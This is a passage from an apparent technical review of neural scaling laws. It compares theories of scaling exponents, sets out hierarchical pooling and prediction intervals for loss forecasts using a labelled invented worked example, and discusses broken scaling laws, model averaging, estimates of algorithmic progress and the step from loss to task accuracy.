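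Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives scaling from a different property, Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. This implies that a text's vocabulary grows as a power of its length. Under further assumptions, the part of the text's information that is harder to learn does too. If that power is 0.8, formulas from earlier work give exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for model size. The estimate of 0.8 is nearly the same across languages of very different types, so exponents could in principle depend on the data and still be nearly the same for all ordinary text. Dębowski also notes that published exponents vary enormously, even within single papers, and that theory probably can't explain all of this variation.

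Experiments with artificial data support part of each view. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a network of points, which contain no power laws. The loss still followed power laws, which is consistent with Liu and Gore's view, but the exponents were about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. The team then replaced real text with output from increasingly simple language models. The exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

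Changing the mix of training data can also change the fitted exponent. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared models by how well they predicted the correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The data exponent was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture of text and 0.18 for those trained without code. However, the models without code come from DataDecide, where every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Data and model size therefore grew together, and the 0.18 can't separate their effects. HumanEval is also an extreme case for these models, because it consists entirely of code and they had seen hardly any.

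In particle physics, the effect on the allocation exponent was even larger. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify the sprays of particles produced in collisions (*Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*). The exponent was 0.517 without pretraining and 0.526 after pretraining on the simplest kind of spray, but 0.224 after pretraining on a more varied set. These exponents describe fine-tuning, so they aren't direct evidence about language pretraining.

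Czech and colleagues list a more relevant result from DeepSeek, whose allocation exponent rose from 0.450 on an early version of its dataset to 0.524 on a later one. But Porian and colleagues didn't reproduce the higher exponent that DeepSeek reported for OpenWebText2, so something other than the text may explain part of this change too.

### A comparison that would separate the views

With raw runs from enough studies, a reviewer could fit four versions of the hierarchical model that differ only in how they treat the exponents. All four leave E, A and B free in every study.

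| Version | Exponents in study j | View it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | α = β = 1/3 | Liu and Gore |
| Shared | The same α and β for all studies, estimated from the runs | Universal exponents with other values |
| Varying | Drawn from a common distribution | Differences with no known cause |
| Text-based | β_j = λ₀ + λ₁·x_j + u_j | Exponents set by the data |

In the last version, x_j is the value of g/(2r) measured on the study's training text, and u_j is the remaining variation. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, λ₀ should be near 0 and λ₁ near 1. If Liu and Gore are right, λ₀ should be near 1/3, and λ₁ and the variance of u_j should both be near 0.

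The reviewer should judge the versions on runs left out of the fit. In Videau and colleagues' own set of runs, the Chinchilla form had an R² of 0.992 within the fitted range, only slightly below the 0.998 of their formula. On three much larger runs, the Chinchilla form's average error was 5.2 percent, while their formula's was 0.7 percent. They held out the largest models, the longest runs, and runs beyond the fitted range in both model size and length. A test of shared exponents should also hold out whole studies, to check how much the other studies help predict a new one. The reviewer should repeat the comparison with both formulas, because the choice of formula changed how closely the allocation exponents agreed. The reviewer must also set the rule for dropping undertrained runs in advance and use the same rule for every version.

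The studies also need to use very different texts, because both theories would predict nearly equal exponents if every study trained on English web pages. We therefore can't use the zero heterogeneity among the three compute-optimal estimates pooled earlier to choose between the theories. The most informative new experiment would train one architecture with one tuned recipe on web text, computer code and simplified stories, with runs long enough to separate β from E. The theories' predictions differ enough for this to work, since 1,000 times as many tokens would shrink the data penalty tenfold if β is 1/3 but only 3.6-fold if it is 0.185.

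If the exponents are fixed, complete pooling is correct, and a developer with a new dataset would need only enough runs to estimate E, A and B. Most of the uncertainty would then be in the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. In this theory, that ratio is (B/A)³, so a 5 percent error in B/A becomes a 16 percent error in the ratio. Of Liu and Gore's two fits to the Chinchilla runs, the one with separate terms for width and depth gives 36 tokens per parameter, and the one in the table gives 24.

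If the exponents depend on the type of text, a common mean is useful only for studies with similar data, and the reviewer should pool within types of text or include x_j as a moderator. Partial pooling allows for both possibilities, but a few studies aren't enough to estimate τ well, so the reviewer's starting assumption about τ will affect the result. In the shrinkage example, the estimated exponent for the 20-run study is 0.35 if τ is 0, 0.38 if τ is 0.04 and 0.44 if τ is 0.10. A reviewer with only a few studies should report the results for several values of τ.

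## Turning a pooled estimate into a forecast

A meta-analysis gives a forecaster a pooled exponent, its standard error and an estimate of τ. The exponent describes how quickly loss falls, but to predict the loss itself, the forecaster also needs a starting level and an irreducible loss for the text in question. The developer can estimate both from its own small runs.

### From an exponent to a loss

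Suppose a developer plans a run at 10^24 operations and wants a prediction interval for its loss. The synthesis in this example is invented, and the losses of the small runs come from the refitted Chinchilla law.

The developer first describes the planned run: a transformer with a compute-optimal split and a tuned optimizer, trained on filtered English web text, with the same tokenizer and test text as the small runs. The developer then sets the moderators to match. A meta-regression on 12 tuned studies estimates the compute–loss exponent γ at 0.160 for unfiltered text and 0.015 higher for filtered text, so the mean for comparable studies is 0.175. The standard error of this mean is 0.008, and τ is 0.020.

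The small runs had losses of 2.927 nats at 10^19 operations and 2.306 at 10^21. The curve has to pass through both points, so for any γ they determine E and the reducible loss at 10^21, written R:

L(C) = E + R·(C/10^21)^(−γ), with R = 0.621/(100^γ − 1) and E = 2.306 − R.

The forecaster then simulates many possible outcomes. Each draw takes a mean exponent from its sampling distribution, adds a random deviation with standard deviation τ, solves for R and E, and computes the loss at 10^24. The middle 95 percent of the simulated losses is the prediction interval. In this example the forecaster can skip the simulation, because the predicted loss rises steadily with γ. The prediction interval for γ is

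0.175 ± 2.23·√(0.020² + 0.008²), or 0.127 to 0.223,

where 2.23 is the t value for ten degrees of freedom. Its two ends give the two ends of the interval for the loss.

| γ | R | E | Loss at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.127 | 0.781 | 1.525 | 1.850 |
| 0.175 | 0.501 | 1.805 | 1.954 |
| 0.223 | 0.346 | 1.960 | 2.034 |

A steeper exponent predicts a higher loss because a curve that falls steeply and still passes through both small runs has to flatten out sooner, at a higher E. A forecaster who keeps E at 1.805 and varies only γ gets the direction of this effect wrong and produces an interval that is too narrow.

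| What the forecaster ignores | 95% interval for the loss | Change in width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.85 to 2.03 | |
| Heterogeneity | 1.92 to 1.99 | 63% narrower |
| The link between γ, R and E | 1.91 to 2.01 | 45% narrower |
| Both | 1.94 to 1.97 | 80% narrower |

Drawing γ, R and E independently, each with its correct spread, is the opposite mistake. It gives an interval of about 1.74 to 2.17, more than twice the correct width, because most of the resulting curves don't fit the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also warns that uncertainty about the irreducible loss is tied to uncertainty about the other two coefficients.

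If the synthesis pools α and β instead of γ, the width of the forecast interval also depends on the correlation between α and β. Well-tuned studies mostly report allocation exponents near 0.5 but values of γ from about 0.09 to 0.18, which suggests that α and β rise and fall together. If both average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and their correlation is 0.9, γ has a standard deviation of 0.019. Drawing α and β independently gives 0.014, which makes the interval for γ 27 percent narrower than it should be.

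Noise in the small runs adds to the uncertainty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that errors at the ends of the fitted range affect an extrapolation the most. In this example, an error of 0.01 nats in the larger run shifts the forecast by 0.016 nats, and random errors of that size in both runs widen the interval by about 8 percent.

The assumed τ of 0.020 is probably too small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured γ of 0.093 and quotes values of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian's experiments, compared with 0.178 in the refitted Chinchilla law. With a τ of 0.040 and everything else unchanged, the interval for the loss is 1.73 to 2.09.

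Even the original interval is wide when expressed in compute. On the central curve, reaching a loss of 2.03 nats would take about 9 × 10^22 operations, but reaching 1.85 would take about 10^27.

### Different curves that fit the same runs

Pooling doesn't remove the ambiguity that arises within a study when very different curves fit its runs almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that can prove how good the best possible fit is:

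1. Rewrite the law so that increasing any coefficient never lowers the predicted loss of any run. They do this by replacing A and B with the penalties at the smallest model and dataset, and each exponent with e raised to minus that exponent.
2. Take a box, meaning a range of values for every coefficient. The lowest corner of the box gives the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest corner gives the highest.
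3. Compare these limits with the measured losses. If a box allows predictions of 2.5 to 2.9 nats for a run that measured 3.1, every curve in the box misses by at least 0.2. Combining these unavoidable misses gives a minimum fitting score for the whole box.
4. Discard the box if its minimum is worse than the best score found so far. Otherwise cut it in half and check each part.
5. Stop when the best curve found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest minimum among the remaining boxes.

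A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves that score close to the best. In a test on ten noisy synthetic losses at 10^17 to 10^21 operations, the loss forecasts for 3 × 10^23 operations ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 among curves scoring within 1 percent of the best.

The guarantee applies only to curves of the chosen form. The formula that generated the synthetic data gives a true loss of about 0.045 at that budget, well outside the certified range. The data had no irreducible loss, and their exponent fell from 0.47 to 0.33 partway. A single power law with an added irreducible loss can fit that bend, but the added loss then makes the forecast far too high.

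The 14- to 146-fold spread in required compute at 300 times the largest run comes from real data: 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 Llama 3 runs, 149 runs from Apple, and 81 from Delphi, a series of open models. The certified search needed too much computation at the precision these datasets required, so the figures come from an ordinary local search, and the true ranges could be wider but not narrower. The method also doesn't estimate how probable each curve is.

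A successful forecast from the Delphi runs suggests that the extreme curves may be unlikely. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of the models, reports that the team registered a forecast before a run at 10^23 operations. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, an error of that size in loss is equivalent to a difference of about 11 percent in compute. This is one success with one carefully designed series of models, so it doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere.

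A forecaster who draws whole curves from each study has to decide how much worse than the best curve another curve can score and still be included. To reflect the noise, the limit should be the amount that retraining with other random seeds would change the scores.

### Uncertainty about the formula

The exponent may also change beyond the range of the small runs. A broken scaling law allows for this by joining several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

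L = E + a·C^(−b)·[1 + (C/c)^(1/s)]^(−s·Δb).

Here a is a coefficient, not the allocation exponent. The exponent is b when compute is well below the break at c and b + Δb when it is well above, and s sets how gradual the change is. If the exponent in the refitted Chinchilla law dropped sharply from 0.178 to 0.12 at 10^22 operations, the loss at 10^24 operations would be 2.00 nats instead of 1.96, and the drop could not be predicted from runs of up to 10^21 operations.

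*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended broken scaling laws to several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. On held-out points from Hoffmann's experiments, the unified law's typical error was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the Chinchilla form. It had the lowest error in eight of nine language tests and 14 of 23 image tests. It also beat simplified versions that can approximate the same curves, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its advantage.

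A flexible formula can't locate a break in a scaling curve from runs far from that break. Caballero and colleagues simulated a task without noise, as if they had unlimited training runs, and still needed points close to each break to predict what came after it.

A Bayesian method can average over many possible curve shapes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a transformer on 1.6 million synthetic curves. Some fell smoothly, some had one to three breaks, and some rose before falling again. Given the first part of a new curve, the network outputs a probability distribution for the rest. Across their language datasets, its average error was 1.9 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a broken scaling law and 3.7 percent for a power law with a constant. On the simplest language-modelling curves, the power law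 did slightly better, with 0.10 percent error against 0.13.

The method's intervals don't account for the risk that a steadily falling curve will break again after the forecast starts, which is the case that matters most when forecasting pretraining loss. When a synthetic curve had only downward segments, Lee and colleagues always started the forecast after the last break, because they considered later breaks too hard to predict. The network was therefore never trained to predict a new break in such a curve.

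### Weighting formulas by their forecasts

Forecasters who can't settle on one formula can test several on larger runs. They set aside the runs that used the most compute, fit each formula to the rest, and give more weight to the formulas that best predict the runs they set aside. They then refit every formula to all the runs.

For example, Videau and colleagues held out 112 of the most expensive Farseer runs. Their formula had an average error of 0.60 percent, 3.9 times lower than the Chinchilla form's. With weights proportional to one over the squared error, their formula gets 94 percent and the Chinchilla form 6 percent. The variance of the combined forecast is

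Σ w_m·[V_m + (L_m − L̄)²],

where w_m is the weight of formula m, L_m its forecast, V_m the variance of that forecast, and L̄ the weighted mean. Suppose the two formulas predict 1.95 and 1.88 nats, each with a standard deviation of 0.040. The combined standard deviation is 0.043 with these weights and 0.053 with equal weights.

Such weights can be overconfident because runs from one project share data and code, so 112 runs aren't 112 independent tests. The formula that best predicts somewhat larger runs also may not be the best for runs 1,000 times larger. It is safer to give every plausible formula a minimum weight and to show each formula's forecast separately.

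Allowing for several formulas can widen an interval considerably. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. With the preferred formula, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the ten best formulas gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but the interval was 64 percent wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months. The formulas were chosen by how well they predicted each observation when it was left out of the fit, which tests prediction within the data more than extrapolation.

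### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a version of the Chinchilla form in which each year of progress has the same effect as fixed percentage increases in model size and data. Neither yearly rate was statistically significant on its own, but the combined rate was much more certain because the errors in the two rates were negatively correlated. A forecaster who drew the two rates independently would ignore that correlation and overstate the uncertainty in the combined rate.

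They also compared their scaling exponents with earlier ones. They estimated exponents of 0.068 for model size and 0.040 for data, and summarised these as loss falling roughly as C^(−1/20), close to Kaplan's result and far from Hoffmann's exponents of about 0.3. This comparison mixes different quantities, because Hoffmann's 0.3 describes α and β, the exponents for model size and data, while the 1/20 is an exponent for compute. Hoffmann's compute–loss exponent is about 0.154. In a law that adds separate penalties for model size and data, exponents of 0.068 and 0.040 imply a compute–loss exponent of only 0.025, half the figure they gave.

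Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the range of their data. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, a range where the two earlier laws have similar slopes. They thought omitting E contributed little, because adding it barely changed the exponents. But E can't be estimated well from their data, so this check doesn't rule out the omission as a cause.

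Gundlach and colleagues asked how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan's allocation to Hoffmann's. They took Hoffmann's published law as the truth and calculated the loss of a model with Kaplan's split,

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6)·C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4·C^0.27.

They then found the compute that would reach the same loss with the best split. Dividing the original budget by this amount gives the multiplier

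M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20)·C·(28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The two terms in brackets are the size and data penalties under Kaplan's split. The data penalty shrinks very slowly, so the wrong split does more harm as compute grows. The last column shows the same calculation with the refitted coefficients.

| Compute | M from the full formula | M from the power-law approximation | M with the refitted law |
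|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10^25 | 46 | 31 | 17 |

The approximation, 6.13 × 10^(−12)·C^0.508, omits the size penalty. Gundlach and colleagues recommend it for compute of roughly 10^23 operations or more, but at 10^23 the full formula gives a value more than twice as large. At 10^25 operations, Hoffmann's faulty coefficients give a saving almost three times as large as the refitted law does.

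The multiplier also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's allocation exactly. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and about 1.44 training tokens per parameter. With the same compute, about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, Kaplan's split would have meant 2.3 trillion parameters and fewer than 0.1 tokens per parameter. The full formula gives a saving of about 26-fold at that budget, but under the refitted law PaLM's actual split used only about 1.7 times the necessary compute. Ho and colleagues estimated a 4-fold saving for models of PaLM's scale by comparing the lowest losses under the two laws. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used.

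Their wider estimate of progress shows how strongly a forecast depends on adjusting the coefficients together. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture, and found exponents relating loss to compute of 0.093 and 0.067, respectively. Extrapolating from small models, they estimated a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain by 2023. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives a range of 485- to 35,860-fold if the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 operations. If the other coefficient stays fixed instead, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The exponents' 95 percent intervals were at most ±0.001, far smaller than the change tested, so they are a poor guide to the extrapolation's uncertainty.

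### From loss to capabilities

Many forecasts are about what a model will be able to do, such as pass an exam or write working code. For this the forecaster needs a second curve that relates loss to performance on the task. Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^((L − m)/0.05)),

where m is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. If m is 1.95, the loss interval of 1.85 to 2.03 from the worked example corresponds to accuracies from 91 down to about 37 percent. If m is 1.70, the same interval gives 29 percent or less, hardly better than guessing.

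Both m and how steeply accuracy rises depend on the task, so a forecaster can't get them from a pooled loss exponent and has to estimate them from models with both a measured loss and a test score. Two models with the same average loss can also score differently on a particular task, for example because one saw more code in training. Marin therefore uses a separate two-step regression to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

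Training after pretraining can change the relation again. Ho and colleagues excluded fine-tuning and prompting techniques from their estimates, and Gundlach and colleagues excluded the gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To include these effects, a forecaster needs evidence from models trained and used the same way as the planned one, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty of both curves.
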